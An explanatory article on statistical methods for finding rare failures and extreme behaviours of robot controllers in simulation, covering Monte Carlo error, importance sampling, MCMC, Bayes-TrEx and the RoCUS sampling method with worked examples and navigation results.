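# Searching for extreme and rare robot behaviours in simulation

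## Simulated rollouts and why random testing misses extremes

Simulation testing means running a robot's control software inside a computer model of the robot and its surroundings, often many thousands of times, and recording what the robot does. It is cheaper than road or laboratory trials, and nobody gets hurt. But as the robot gets better, a tester learns less from an ordinary run, because falls, collisions and strange detours may be so rare that ten thousand random runs contain none of them. Physicists had the same difficulty in the 1940s when they tried to compute how many particles get through a barrier, and some of the techniques that roboticists now use to find rare behaviour come from that work.

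An alternative to testing is to prove that the robot never fails. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this approach, called formal verification, with black-box testing. Formal verification starts from a mathematical model of the system and can show that no failure exists, but it scales badly. Black-box testing requires only that the tester can choose the inputs and observe the outputs, and it is often the only feasible option for a large system with learned parts.

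### A walking robot on bumpy ground

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the physics simulator MuJoCo to test a learned walking policy for the Go2, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog. The policy is the *controller*, the rule that turns what the robot senses into actions.

At each step the robot takes, the simulator puts a bump or a hollow near its feet. Each one is described by its distance ahead (0.1 to 0.8 m), its distance to the side (up to 0.3 m either way), its radius (0.1 to 0.5 m) and its height (−0.1 to 0.1 m). He et al. divide each range into ten bins, which gives 10,000 possible bumps or hollows per step. A *scenario* is one setting of everything the tester can vary, here the full sequence of bumps and hollows. A test run has up to 30 steps, so there are as many as 10^120 scenarios,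 too many to try them all. A *rollout* is one simulated run of the controller in one scenario.

The *base distribution*, written P0, gives the assumed probability of each scenario in ordinary use. For the Go2 it is uniform, so every piece of ground is equally likely at every step. Real ground is surely not like that, and a failure rate computed under P0 holds only for P0. Testers can also choose P0 in other ways. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a commercial truck's driving software by adding errors to the perceived position of a nearby vehicle. They assumed bell-shaped errors whose spread grows with distance, rather than measuring those of a real sensor, and treated them as the worst that a safety specification would allow. A sensor that meets the specification should then do no worse than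 the simulated one.

A *behaviour measure* is a number computed from a rollout, such as the robot's greatest tilt or the lowest height of its body. A *threshold* is a cutoff that turns this number into a yes-or-no result, such as whether the robot fell. He and colleagues count the Go2 as fallen if its body drops below 0.15 m or tilts by more than 1.3 radians (about 74 degrees). They also count a failure when the body or a thigh hits something with more than 80 newtons of force, when the robot slows below 0.05 m/s, and when it runs out of time. Behaviour measures need not concern failure. A tester may also want to know what the robot is doing when its path length or jerkiness is unusually high.

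By these criteria the Go2 fails in 3.58 of every 10,000 rollouts, or about once in 2,800. That number is its *failure probability*, p.

### Any failure, likely failures, or a rate

"Looking for failures" can mean at least three tasks, and a method that is good at one may be poor at another. Corso and colleagues define *falsification* as finding any scenario in which the system fails, *most-likely failure analysis* as finding the failing scenario with the highest probability under P0, and *failure probability estimation* as estimating p. *Algorithms for Validation*, a November 2026 textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers falsification and failure probability estimation among the sampling methods, before formal methods.

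The second task has a broader version that suits the study of behaviour better. A single most likely failure illustrates one way of failing, and an engineer usually wants to see the range. So the tester asks for many scenarios, drawn with probability proportional to

P0(x) · fail(x),

where fail(x) is 1 if the rollout in scenario x crosses the threshold and 0 if it does not. This is the base distribution with everything except the failures cut away. Common failures turn up often in such a sample and freakish ones seldom. Warner and colleagues set up their truck problem in this form.

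Their results show how far apart the aims can lie. In the test, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck. Warner and colleagues first ran 2,000 rollouts with errors drawn at random from P0, which took 26 hours and produced no collision. They then tried two targeted searches. In adaptive stress testing, a reinforcement-learning agent learns to inject sensor errors that make the truck crash, with a reward for errors that are likely under P0. After training, 94.6% of its 300 test runs ended in a collision. The other search, a generative model trained on ever more dangerous errors, managed 3.1%, or nine collisions. For somebody who wants a crash, any crash, the first search is the obvious choice. But the errors behind the nine collisions were far more probable: their average log-probability was about −1,491, against −2,870 for adaptive stress testing. (The comparison is a little rough, because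 the log-probabilities add up only until the moment of collision, so an early crash scores better.)

The 94.6% and 3.1% figures measure how often the truck crashes when somebody is trying to make it crash, not its overall probability of failure. The searches also took more computation than the 300 runs alone, since each needed 1,000 training runs first. Before that, Warner and colleagues had tuned adaptive stress testing with 300 runs for each setting they tried.

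### What it costs to count failures

*Plain Monte Carlo* estimates p by drawing N scenarios independently from P0, running them all, and dividing the number of failures by N.

How accurate is the answer? Each rollout contributes 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its mean is p and its variance is p(1 − p). The average of N independent rollouts has variance p(1 − p)/N, and the square root of that is the standard error. What matters for a rare event is the size of the error next to p itself. An error of 0.001 is trivial if p is one half and hopeless if p is one in a million. Dividing the standard error by p gives the *relative error*:

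sqrt(p(1 − p)/N) / p = sqrt((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/sqrt(Np) when p is small.

Np is the number of failures the tester expects to see. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100 failures, however rare they are, and 1% takes 10,000. For the Go2, He and colleagues calculate that seeing 100 failures takes about 280,000 rollouts. For a robot with p = 10^-5, it takes ten million, or about 116 days on one processor at one second per rollout.

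This computing time is not always prohibitive. He and colleagues ran 1,500 simulation workers in parallel, which would cut the 116 days to less than two hours. Brute force is sensible with a fast simulator and a failure probability of 10^-5, but not when the simulator is slow or p is much smaller. The truck simulation took about 47 seconds per run, so ten million runs would need about 15 years of simulator time.

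The 10% is also only a standard error. A tester who wants 95% confidence of landing within 10% of the truth needs nearly four times as many rollouts, about 38 million under the usual normal approximation. Lam and Meesena (2026), in *Safe Start*, derive a more cautious figure from Chebyshev's inequality, which holds whatever the shape of the distribution. To be within a fraction ε of p with confidence 1 − α, it is enough to have

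N = (1 − p) / (p ε² α),

and with ε = 0.1, α = 0.05 and p = 10^-5 this is 200 million.

Lam and Meesena note that with far too few rollouts, the most probable outcome is no failures at all. The estimate is then exactly zero, which is a worse problem than a wide error bar. With 10,000 rollouts and p = 10^-5, the chance of this is about 90%. A zero still carries some information. If p were above 0.0015, 2,000 clean runs in a row would have had less than a 5% chance. The truck's 2,000 clean runs therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, a collision rate above roughly one in 670 for that manoeuvre and that noise, but they don't rule out lower rates.

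### The same arithmetic on the road

The best-known use of this reasoning is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, in which Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles real self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Their benchmark was the 2013 American road death rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Suppose first that the cars never have a fatal crash. If the chance of getting through one mile without a death is R, the chance of getting through n miles is R^n. To claim a reliability of at least R with confidence C, the tester needs R^n to be no more than 1 − C, which gives

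n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

For 95% confidence, the required distance is about 3 divided by the failure rate per mile, or 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

That calculation assumes no deaths, so it understates the driving needed for real cars, which do crash. To estimate the death rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, a tester must observe (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which at the benchmark rate takes 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. If the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of showing that they are safer takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years. If they are only 5% safer, it takes 215 billion miles. More common events take much less driving to test. Showing that the rate of reported injuries is no worse than the human rate takes 3.9 million miles,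 or two months, if none occur during the test.

For scale, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015. Fleets have grown since, but the formula has not changed. Kalra and Paddock regarded their own numbers as optimistic because they treated the human death rate as known and fixed, when it is an estimate and changes over time.

One objection is that they start from complete ignorance. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to the System Safety mailing list by a researcher who had revisited the problem with colleagues, argues that nobody would build an autonomous car without abundant precautions. The realistic question is how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had. This seems right, but the researcher also says that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the final confidence depends heavily on how much confidence could be justified at the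 start.

In a simulator, testers can choose scenarios instead of waiting for them to occur on the road, which makes a different kind of estimate possible.

### Importance sampling

Suppose the tester draws scenarios from some other distribution q, under which failures are common, and counts them. The count will be far too high, of course. But the tester knows by how much q favours each scenario, and can correct for it. This is *importance sampling*, and q is the *proposal distribution*. Each failure counts for its weight, w(x) = P0(x)/q(x), rather than for 1:

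estimate of p = (1/N) · [w(x1) fail(x1) + … + w(xN) fail(xN)], with x1, …, xN drawn from q.

A scenario that q makes a hundred times too frequent gets a weight of one hundredth. To see that the estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, take the expected value of a single term. It is a sum over all scenarios (or an integral, if they vary continuously):

Σ q(x) · [P0(x)/q(x)] · fail(x) = Σ P0(x) · fail(x) = p.

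The q cancels, provided that it gives some probability to every failure that P0 allows. Any failure that q cannot produce is missing from the sum, and weighting cannot correct for it. For this reason, He and colleagues mix in a 1% share of uniform draws whenever they use their proposal distribution for the Go2, which follows a learned risk score.

Any q that meets the condition is right on average, but some are enormously better than others. The variance of the estimate is

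(1/N) · [Σ P0(x)² fail(x)/q(x) − p²],

and there is a choice of q that makes it zero. It is the base distribution restricted to failures and scaled up to sum to one:

ideal q(x) = P0(x) · fail(x) / p.

Every draw from it is a failure, and every draw has the same weight, namely p. A single rollout would give the exact answer.

Corso and colleagues give two reasons why nobody can use this proposal directly. The system is a black box, so the tester does not know in advance which scenarios fail, and the formula contains p, which the tester is trying to find. The proposal is still the right target, and practical importance samplers are designed to approximate it. It is also the distribution of typical failures from the second aim above, so anyone who can sample from it has good examples to show an engineer, even while p remains unknown.

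### One example in full

A single normal variable X, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, is enough to show all this. A draw fails if X exceeds 4, which has a true probability of 3.17 × 10^-5, and the budget is 10,000 draws.

Plain Monte Carlo produces 0.317 failures on average, so its relative error is 1/sqrt(0.317), or about 178%. 73% of such experiments give an estimate of zero. Most of the others have one failure and give 10^-4, the smallest possible nonzero estimate, which is already more than three times too high.

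Now draw from N(4, 1) instead, a normal distribution of the same width centred on the threshold. Half the draws are failures. The weight is the ratio of the two bell curves:

w(x) = exp(−x²/2) / exp(−(x − 4)²/2) = exp(8 − 4x).

The weight is about 0.00034 at x = 4 and 0.000006 at x = 5. With these weights, the first term in the brackets of the variance formula is exp(16) times the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 8, and this product equals 5.53 × 10^-9. Subtracting p² leaves 4.52 × 10^-9. The square root of that, divided by p, is 2.12, and 10,000 draws reduce it by a factor of 100, so the relative error is about 2%. Plain Monte Carlo would need 70 million draws to match it.

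A proposal that produces more failures does not always give a better estimate. With the proposal centred on 8, practically every draw is a failure, but the relative error with 10,000 draws goes back up to about 105%. Nearly nine tenths of the true probability lies between 4 and 4.5, because the bell curve falls so steeply there. N(8, 1) puts only about two of its 10,000 draws in that range, so the estimate depends on those two. Lam and Meesena describe such schemes as "double-edged swords" that perform very poorly when badly tuned.

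It is harder to see where to put the proposal for a robot than in one dimension, and the weights can become very uneven. He and colleagues tested a real robot arm that had to put a banana on a plate, using 50 trials chosen by importance sampling. They report an effective sample size of 12.4, meaning that the 50 unevenly weighted trials gave about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones. They estimated that the original controller failed 11% of the time, with a 95% interval from 6% to 17%. A further problem for the walking robot is that each rollout's weight is a product with one factor for every step. With a 1% uniform share, a single factor can be as large as 100, so two such steps could give one rollout a weight of 10,000.

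Testers who cannot find a good proposal in one go can use multilevel splitting, which approaches the failures through a series of easier thresholds, or tail fitting, which extrapolates from the most extreme of the ordinary rollouts.

### Markov chain Monte Carlo

There is also a way to draw from the ideal proposal without knowing p. *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) produces a chain of scenarios, each a small random change to the one before. In the Metropolis-Hastings version, let π(x) be the wanted distribution, known only up to a constant factor, and let T(x → x′) be the probability of suggesting x′ when the chain is at x. The chain moves to x′ with probability

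min(1, [π(x′) T(x′ → x)] / [π(x) T(x → x′)]),

and otherwise stays where it is and counts x again. If the suggestions are symmetric, T cancels and only the ratio π(x′)/π(x) remains. A move to a more probable scenario always goes through, and a move to a less probable one goes through some of the time. Provided that the suggestions can eventually reach every part of π, the chain in the long run visits each scenario in proportion to π. Since the rule uses only a ratio, any constant factor drops out, and π can simply be P0(x) · fail(x). Take the normal example again, with the chain at 4.2. A suggested move to 4.5 succeeds with probability 0.27, a move to 4.1 always succeeds, and a move to 3.9 never does, because 3.9 is not a failure. For the Go2, where P0 is uniform, the rule becomes very simple: change the ground a little, and keep the change if the robot still fails.

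The method has several drawbacks. The chain needs a failing scenario to start from, so the tester has to solve the falsification problem first. Successive scenarios resemble each other, so a thousand of them may carry no more information than a few dozen independent draws. Where safe scenarios separate two groups of failures, a chain of small changes may take extremely long to cross from one to the other. And since p has dropped out of the rule, the tester cannot estimate it from the chain alone, and gets a collection of typical failures without learning how often they happen.

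## RoCUS: turning a behaviour measure into a sampling target

MCMC can draw typical failures, but only if the tester can say exactly what counts as a failure and already has one to start from. Much of what people want to know about a robot doesn't come in that form. There is no agreed jerkiness at which an arm's movement becomes a failure, yet an engineer may want to see the situations in which the arm moves unusually jerkily. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2020), in *RoCUS*, proposed a way to sample such situations. RoCUS, short for Robot Controller Understanding via Sampling, replaces the all-or-nothing fail(x) with a weight g(x) that rises smoothly as the behaviour gets closer to what the tester asked for. The chain then draws scenarios in proportion to

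P0(x) · g(x).

RoCUS samples a scenario often if it is reasonably likely in ordinary use and also produces the behaviour strongly. The method consists almost entirely of choosing g well.

Zhou and colleagues care most about what they call emergent behaviours, which nobody wrote into the controller's objective. An arm trained only to bring its hand to a target may move smoothly towards some targets and jerkily towards others. Most of their behaviour measures are averages along the robot's path. The tester picks a quantity V, adds it up along the path and divides by the path's length L:

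b = (1/L) ∫ V ds.

If V is the distance to the nearest obstacle, b is the average clearance. If V is the size of the jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes, b is the average jerkiness. Dividing by L keeps b from growing just because the path is longer. *Techniques for Interpretability and Transparency of Black-Box Models* (Zhou, 2023), a doctoral thesis that presents the method at greater length, adds a measure of the robot's speed near obstacles. This measure is an average speed that gives more weight to points close to an obstacle, since fast collisions do more damage.

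### Bayes-TrEx and the hand-set tolerance

The weight g comes from earlier work on image classifiers by many of the same researchers. *Bayes-TrEx* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) looks for images on which a classifier has a particular confidence, such as images it rates as half corgi and half loaf of bread. Altering an image bit by bit until the classifier is undecided usually produces an image nobody would encounter in practice, so *Bayes-TrEx* searches a distribution of realistic images, which serves as P0, for images that produce the chosen confidence.

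MCMC fails if "the wanted confidence" means exactly 0.5. The images with that confidence form a surface in the space of all images, and a surface has no volume, just as a line has no area. If a chain starts away from the surface, the density is zero at its current point and at practically every point it could move to. The acceptance rule then divides zero by zero, which doesn't indicate where the surface is. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a more refined sampler, follows the slope of the density, but here the slope is also zero. Even a chain that started on the surface would almost never step to another point on it.

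Booth and colleagues got round this by adding imaginary noise. Suppose that somebody reads the classifier's confidence f(x) from an instrument with normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ, and that the instrument shows exactly the wanted value p. Which images could have produced the reading? Those with f(x) near p are good candidates and those far away are poor ones, in proportion to

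g(x) = exp(−(f(x) − p)² / (2σ²)).

This weight is never zero, so the chain can start anywhere and move towards the surface. As σ shrinks, the samples match the target more closely but become harder to draw. With a large σ, they look like ordinary draws from P0.

Booth and colleagues set σ by hand, at 0.05 in every experiment, and this worked well enough. When they sampled handwritten digits that the classifier should split evenly between 1 and 7, its average confidence was 0.49 in each. Among 10,000 ordinary test images, only 12 were close to ambiguous to the classifier (40% to 60% confidence in each of two classes), and they covered 10 of the 45 possible pairs of digits. Bayes-TrEx produced ambiguous images for 38 pairs.

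It also found confident mistakes. Zhou told Gordon (2021), in *More transparency and understanding into machine behaviors*, that these are especially alarming because users trust a confident answer and the error may go unnoticed for a long time. In one computer-drawn scene with only cubes and cylinders, the classifier was 97.1% confident that the scene contained a sphere. When Booth and colleagues removed one small red cylinder, its confidence fell to 0.1%.

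A less convincing result concerns a digit classifier adapted to a new style of image. Adaptation raised its accuracy on that style from 61% to 71%. But on images that Bayes-TrEx found by searching for high-confidence predictions, the adapted version was right only 72% of the time, compared with 80% for the unadapted version. Booth and colleagues took this as evidence that the adapted version was overconfident. They labelled only 100 images for each version, though, so the 8-point gap is not much larger than its standard error of about 6 points.

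When the chain finds nothing, the sampler may be stuck or the behaviour may be very rare. Booth and colleagues faced this problem when they used a generator of sharper, more realistic digits and got hardly any images that left the classifier undecided. To check whether the sampler was stuck or the classifier was almost never undecided about sharp images, they deliberately trained a second classifier to be undecided. The same sampler then succeeded for all ten pairs of digits they tried, so it was working. The same check should be useful with robots, where a tester could plant a behaviour in the controller and see whether the search finds it. Booth and colleagues warn, however, that a search that finds no bad examples does not show that a system is free of defects, and that people may trust the system too much afterwards.

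### Matching mode: choosing the tolerance from a fraction

A classifier's confidence always lies between 0 and 1, so a tolerance σ of 0.05 means much the same thing for every classifier, but robot measures have no common scale. For one of the controllers that Zhou and colleagues studied, path length averages 203 and average jerk 0.00184. If the tester wants small values of both and sets the target to 0 and σ to 0.05, a typical jerk gets a weight of 0.999, so the tolerance rules out nothing. A typical path length gets a weight so small that a computer rounds it to zero.

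Zhou and colleagues therefore let the tester choose a fraction α and work out σ from that. In *matching mode*, where the tester wants a particular value b*, the weight has the same form as before,

g(x) = exp(−(b(x) − b*)² / (2σ²)),

and σ is the number for which a fraction α of ordinary rollouts have a measure between b* − √3 σ and b* + √3 σ. In practice, the tester draws a batch of scenarios from P0, runs them, widens an interval around b* until it contains a fraction α of the results, and divides the interval's half-width by √3.

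The √3 comes from matching the variance of the normal tolerance to that of a simpler tolerance with a sharp cutoff. Suppose the tester accepted every rollout within c of the target and no others. The errors of the imaginary instrument would then have a uniform distribution of width 2c. The variance of a uniform distribution is its width squared divided by 12, which here is (2c)²/12 = c²/3. Setting this equal to σ², the variance of the normal tolerance, gives c = √3 σ.

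With the hard-edged tolerance, the tester could do without MCMC by running ordinary scenarios, discarding those outside the interval, and keeping exactly a fraction α. Setting α = 0.1 would then select the tenth of ordinary behaviour closest to the target, which is much easier to think about than a value of σ. This interpretation holds only approximately for the normal tolerance, because it has soft edges. A rollout at the end of the interval still has a weight of exp(−3/2), or 0.22, and some samples come from outside the interval.

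This choice also makes the units irrelevant. If the tester switches from metres to centimetres, every measured value and the target become 100 times larger. The interval that contains a fraction α of the rollouts becomes 100 times wider, so σ also becomes 100 times larger. The weight depends only on the ratio (b − b*)/σ, which stays the same.

Zhou's thesis says that it uses the Bayesian terms "quite liberally". P0 is the prior, g is the likelihood, and their product, scaled to sum to one, is the posterior. The "observation" is what the tester wishes to see, so nothing is inferred from data. Keeping P0 separate lets the tester replace it with the conditions expected in deployment when they differ from those used in development.

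### Maximal mode: when the target is infinity

Often the tester wants the behaviour to be as strong as possible, not to match a particular value. Using matching mode with a very large target for this backfires. Suppose a measure is normally distributed over ordinary rollouts, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and α is 0.1. Multiplying the bell curve by the weight gives another bell curve, with mean b*/(1 + σ²).

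With b* = 2, σ is 0.42 and the samples average 1.69. With b* = 4, the interval has to reach down to 1.28 to include a tenth of the rollouts. This raises σ to 1.57, and the samples average only 1.15, so the higher target produces a lower average. With b* = 1,000, σ is 577 and the average is 0.003, which makes the samples practically indistinguishable from ordinary rollouts. If b* is infinite, no finite σ works.

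*Maximal mode* avoids this by squeezing the measure into a range that has an upper end. First the tester standardises it, using the mean and standard deviation over ordinary rollouts:

z = (b − mean) / (standard deviation).

Then z goes through the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1:

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

An average rollout has β = 0.5, and an infinitely strong behaviour would have β = 1. The target is now 1, which is an ordinary number at a finite distance from every rollout. The weight becomes

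g(x) = exp(−(1 − β(x))² / (2σ²)),

and σ is the number for which a fraction α of ordinary rollouts have β above 1 − √3 σ. The interval has only a lower half because β cannot exceed 1. To look for unusually small values, the tester puts a minus sign in front of the measure. For a measure that is never negative, matching mode with a target of 0 has much the same purpose.

Standardising has to come first because the sigmoid is steep only within a few units of zero. The raw path length of 203 would give a β that differs from 1 only in about the 88th decimal place, and the raw jerk of 0.00184 would give 0.5005. In both cases, β would differ too little between rollouts to be useful. Standardising also removes the effect of units, since changing the scale multiplies the measure and its standard deviation by the same factor.

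### A worked example

The same normally distributed measure, with α = 0.1, can also illustrate maximal mode. A tenth of ordinary rollouts lie more than 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. At that threshold β is 0.783, so √3 σ = 0.217 and σ is about 0.125. Since g depends on the scenario only through the measure, the measure's distribution among the samples is the ordinary bell curve multiplied by g and scaled to integrate to one.

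| Standard deviations above the mean | β | Weight g | Base density | Base density × g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.0004 | 0.399 | 0.00014 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.10 | 0.242 | 0.024 |
| 1.57 | 0.828 | 0.39 | 0.116 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.64 | 0.054 | 0.034 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.93 | 0.0044 | 0.0041 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.99 | 0.00013 | 0.00013 |

The last column peaks near 1.6 standard deviations. About three quarters of the samples fall within the top tenth of ordinary rollouts. About 2% exceed 3 standard deviations, compared with 0.13% of ordinary rollouts.

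The samples stop there because the sigmoid flattens out. Going from 3 to 4 standard deviations raises the weight by only about 6%, while the base density falls about 33-fold. If the scenario is the measure itself and proposals are symmetric, a chain at 3 therefore accepts a proposed move to 4 about 3% of the time. Rollouts at 4 standard deviations are about as rare in the output as exactly average ones.

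In this example, RoCUS also can't make any kind of rollout, however extreme, more than about 16 times as common among the samples as it is in ordinary testing. The weight never exceeds 1 and averages 0.064 over ordinary rollouts, so the largest possible increase is a factor of 1/0.064. A failure that happens once in a million ordinary rollouts would still appear only about once in 64,000 samples, so RoCUS with α = 0.1 is useful for finding uncommon behaviour but not rare failures.

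A smaller α moves the samples outwards. With α = 0.001, σ falls to 0.025 and the peak moves to about 3.1 standard deviations.

### Running the chain, and controllers that roll dice

Once σ is fixed, the tester runs Metropolis-Hastings with P0(x) · g(x) as the target distribution. Because g is never zero, the chain doesn't need to start from a failing scenario, but its early samples still depend on the starting point. Each run in Zhou's thesis therefore discarded the first 5,000 of its 10,000 steps. A run took one to three hours on a consumer-grade computer with one graphics card, which Zhou considers acceptable for a tool that engineers use offline. A tester can save time by running several chains in parallel, though each must discard its own early samples.

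So far, a scenario has always led to the same rollout, but some controllers can produce different rollouts from the same scenario. A *rapidly exploring random tree* (RRT) is a path planner that first tries to go straight to the goal. If an obstacle is in the way, it picks a random point, tries to connect it to the nearest point it can already reach, and tries the goal again from there. An RRT run twice on the same map will usually return two different paths, so the measure b(x) has no single value.

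Zhou and colleagues treat the random draws as part of what they sample. Call the draws u. Given both the scenario and u, the rollout is fully determined, so the chain can move through pairs (x, u) in proportion to

P0(x) · p(u) · g(x, u),

where p(u) is the probability of the draws in normal operation. Each step suggests a new scenario together with new draws, and accepts or rejects them together. For a learned controller that adds normal noise to its actions, u is the list of noise values.

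The number of random points the RRT planner will need isn't known beforehand, so Zhou and colleagues start with an empty list and add a point only when the planner needs one. In later steps the chain shifts each point on the list a little, and the list grows if the changed scenario needs more. The same approach works for randomness in the surroundings, such as an object that slides unpredictably when the robot pushes it, provided that the simulator lets the tester set the random draws and work out their probability. Testers can't do this in a real laboratory. For that case, Zhou and colleagues suggest treating each real run as if it were the only possible one, or repeating the scenario and averaging, but they left both to later work.

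When the planner's random draws are sampled along with the map, an unusually long path may come from an awkward map, or from an easy map on which the planner happened to pick bad points. Both are genuine behaviours of the controller, but an engineer who wants to know which maps are awkward would have to rerun the sampled maps with fresh draws.

### Why representative examples, and at what price

Zhou and colleagues want people to understand when a robot shows a given behaviour, and a spread of fairly strong and fairly likely examples is better for this than a set of the most extreme ones. The obvious alternative to RoCUS is to run the controller in N random scenarios and keep the k with the strongest behaviour. Zhou and colleagues object that as N grows, the k scenarios become more extreme but also more alike, because they cluster around the single strongest case. Zhou's thesis gives the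 example of a self-driving car that swerves most for a farm animal, less for a pedestrian and least for a dangling tree branch. The tester sees only the pedestrian and the branch if N is too small, and only the farm animal if N is too large, so neither gives a correct picture of when the car swerves.

This is a good reason to prefer representative examples but a weaker one to prefer RoCUS, because the crowding comes from holding k fixed while N grows. A tester who always keeps the top tenth avoids it, since the top tenth of 100,000 rollouts is no more extreme on average than the top tenth of 1,000. In the normal example, the top tenth averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, slightly more than the RoCUS samples' 1.69.

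Zhou also objects that the hard cutoff treats all rollouts above it alike and discards those just below it, whereas g changes gradually. This is true, although g is also nearly flat beyond 3 standard deviations.

The remaining argument for RoCUS is that keeping only the top k rollouts wastes the other N − k. With α = 0.1 the waste is tolerable, because 10,000 rollouts still give the tester 1,000 independent examples. A RoCUS run of the same length gives 5,000, but these resemble their neighbours in the chain, and RoCUS also needs ordinary rollouts to find σ. The chain should have a clear advantage when α is much smaller and ordinary testing would discard nearly every rollout.

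A small α also makes RoCUS awkward to set up, because the tester needs enough ordinary rollouts inside the interval to find σ. With α = 0.001, only about ten in a batch of 10,000 fall inside it. Estimating that fraction to within 10% takes about 100,000 rollouts, which would already give the tester about 100 examples of the behaviour without running a chain. A rough σ may be good enough, because an error in it only makes the samples somewhat more or less extreme than intended. The tester could also set σ by hand, or lower it gradually during the run as Booth and colleagues suggest, but would then no longer know α.

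A small α also makes the chain less mobile. Suppose two groups of jerky scenarios are separated by scenarios with average jerkiness. With α = 0.1, the weight at the mean is about a thousandth of the weight at the peak, so a chain of small steps can sometimes get across. With α = 0.001, that ratio is about 10^-86, so the chain will stay in whichever group it reached first unless a proposed step is large enough to jump the gap.

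Maximal mode also requires the measure to have a finite variance, which a natural measure may lack. Suppose a tester uses one divided by the smallest distance to an obstacle, and distances close to zero are about as common as slightly larger ones. Occasional rollouts then give enormous values, and the standard deviation keeps growing as the tester adds rollouts. Dividing by this standard deviation gives nearly every rollout a z close to 0 and a β close to 0.5. σ approaches 0.5/√3, or 0.29, so an ordinary rollout has a weight of 0.22 and the most extreme possible one has a weight of 1. The chain would then favour extremes by a factor of less than five. The tester can avoid the problem by using the distance itself and looking for small values.

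For a tester who wants the single worst case, RoCUS is the wrong tool, and an optimiser that simply climbs towards higher values is a better choice. Like any such chain, RoCUS also returns no failure probability. In principle, the tester could recover one with the help of the ordinary rollouts that set σ:

p = (average of g over ordinary rollouts) · (average of fail(x)/g(x) over the samples).

Zhou and colleagues do not do this. With α = 0.1 it would not help much with very rare failures, because such failures can be at most about 16 times as common among the samples as in ordinary testing.

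## RoCUS: what it found in navigation and arm-reaching controllers

Zhou and colleagues tried RoCUS on two simulated tasks: a robot crossing an arena full of obstacles, and a robot arm reaching around a divider on a table. They studied three controllers on each task, hoping to learn things from samples of a chosen behaviour that they couldn't learn from a success rate.

### The behaviour measures

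The table lists all the measures. L is the length of the path, ds is a small piece of the path, and d is the distance to the nearest obstacle.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Path length | L = ∫ ds |
| Average velocity, acceleration or jerk | (1/L) ∫ (size of the velocity, acceleration or jerk) ds |
| Straight-line deviation | (1/L) ∫ (distance from the straight line between start and finish) ds |
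| Obstacle clearance | (1/L) ∫ d ds |
| Near-obstacle velocity | ∫ (speed/d) ds divided by ∫ (1/d) ds |
| Legibility | (1/L) ∫ p(goal given position) ds |

Legibility describes how well an onlooker could guess where the robot is going while it is still on its way.

Averages along a path weight every centimetre equally, however long the robot takes to cover it. A robot that covers one metre at 1 m/s and the next at 0.1 m/s has an average velocity of 0.55 m/s by this definition, although it takes 11 seconds to cover the two metres. Time spent standing still doesn't affect the average. Averaging also hides brief events. A robot that passes within 2 cm of one obstacle but stays well away from the others still has a comfortable average clearance. The smallest distance to an obstacle along the path is a better measure for testers worried about collisions, and RoCUS can use it just as easily.

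Zhou and colleagues contrast emergent behaviours with *intentional* ones, which the controller's objective specifies. The objective of all three arm controllers is to bring the hand to the target, so the final distance between hand and target is intentional. Smoothness would become intentional if the designer penalised jerk. Emergent behaviour can come from the geometry of the robot's joints, chance in training, or tendencies built into the type of model.

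### Crossing an arena

The arena is a square with sides of 2.4 units, and the robot is a point that travels from near the lower left corner to near the upper right. Each scenario has 15 obstacle points scattered at random over the middle of the arena, so 30 coordinates describe the scenario. A point on its own makes a round obstacle with a radius of about 0.065, and points close together merge into irregular shapes.

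The first controller is the random-tree planner (RRT) from the previous section, without the smoothing that engineers often apply to its paths. The second is a neural network that Zhou and colleagues trained to imitate smoothed versions of the planner's paths. Its only inputs are the robot's position and the distances to obstacles in 16 directions. The network has no memory, and the robot gets stuck in about 10% of runs.

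The third controller, a *dynamical system*, uses a formula that Huber, Billard and Slotine published in 2019. It starts with a velocity that points straight at the goal and bends it near obstacles. Let Γ be the robot's distance from an obstacle's centre divided by the distance from the centre to the surface in the same direction, so that Γ is 1 at the surface and 2 at twice that distance from the centre. The controller multiplies the part of the velocity along the line to the centre by 1 − 1/Γ and the part along the surface by 1 + 1/Γ. At Γ = 2, this halves the robot's approach speed and increases its sideways speed by half. At the surface, the approach speed is zero and the robot slides around the obstacle. The same factors apply after the robot has passed the obstacle, so its path bends around the back unnecessarily, which is known as the *tail effect*.

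For each measure, the table compares the mean over ordinary rollouts with the mean over the RoCUS samples.

| Measure and target | Dynamical system | Imitation network | Random-tree planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line deviation, towards 0 | 0.256 → 0.084 | 0.378 → 0.301 | 0.470 → 0.162 |
| Average jerk (× 10^-4), towards 0 | 18.4 → 14.6 | 6.95 → 3.19 | 4.24 → 2.79 |
| Legibility, as low as possible | 0.819 → 0.650 | 0.877 → 0.784 | 0.798 → 0.669 |
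| Obstacle clearance, towards 0 | 0.309 → 0.229 | 0.262 → 0.218 | 0.312 → 0.241 |
| Obstacle clearance, as high as possible | 0.309 → 0.611 | 0.262 → 0.387 | 0.312 → 0.442 |

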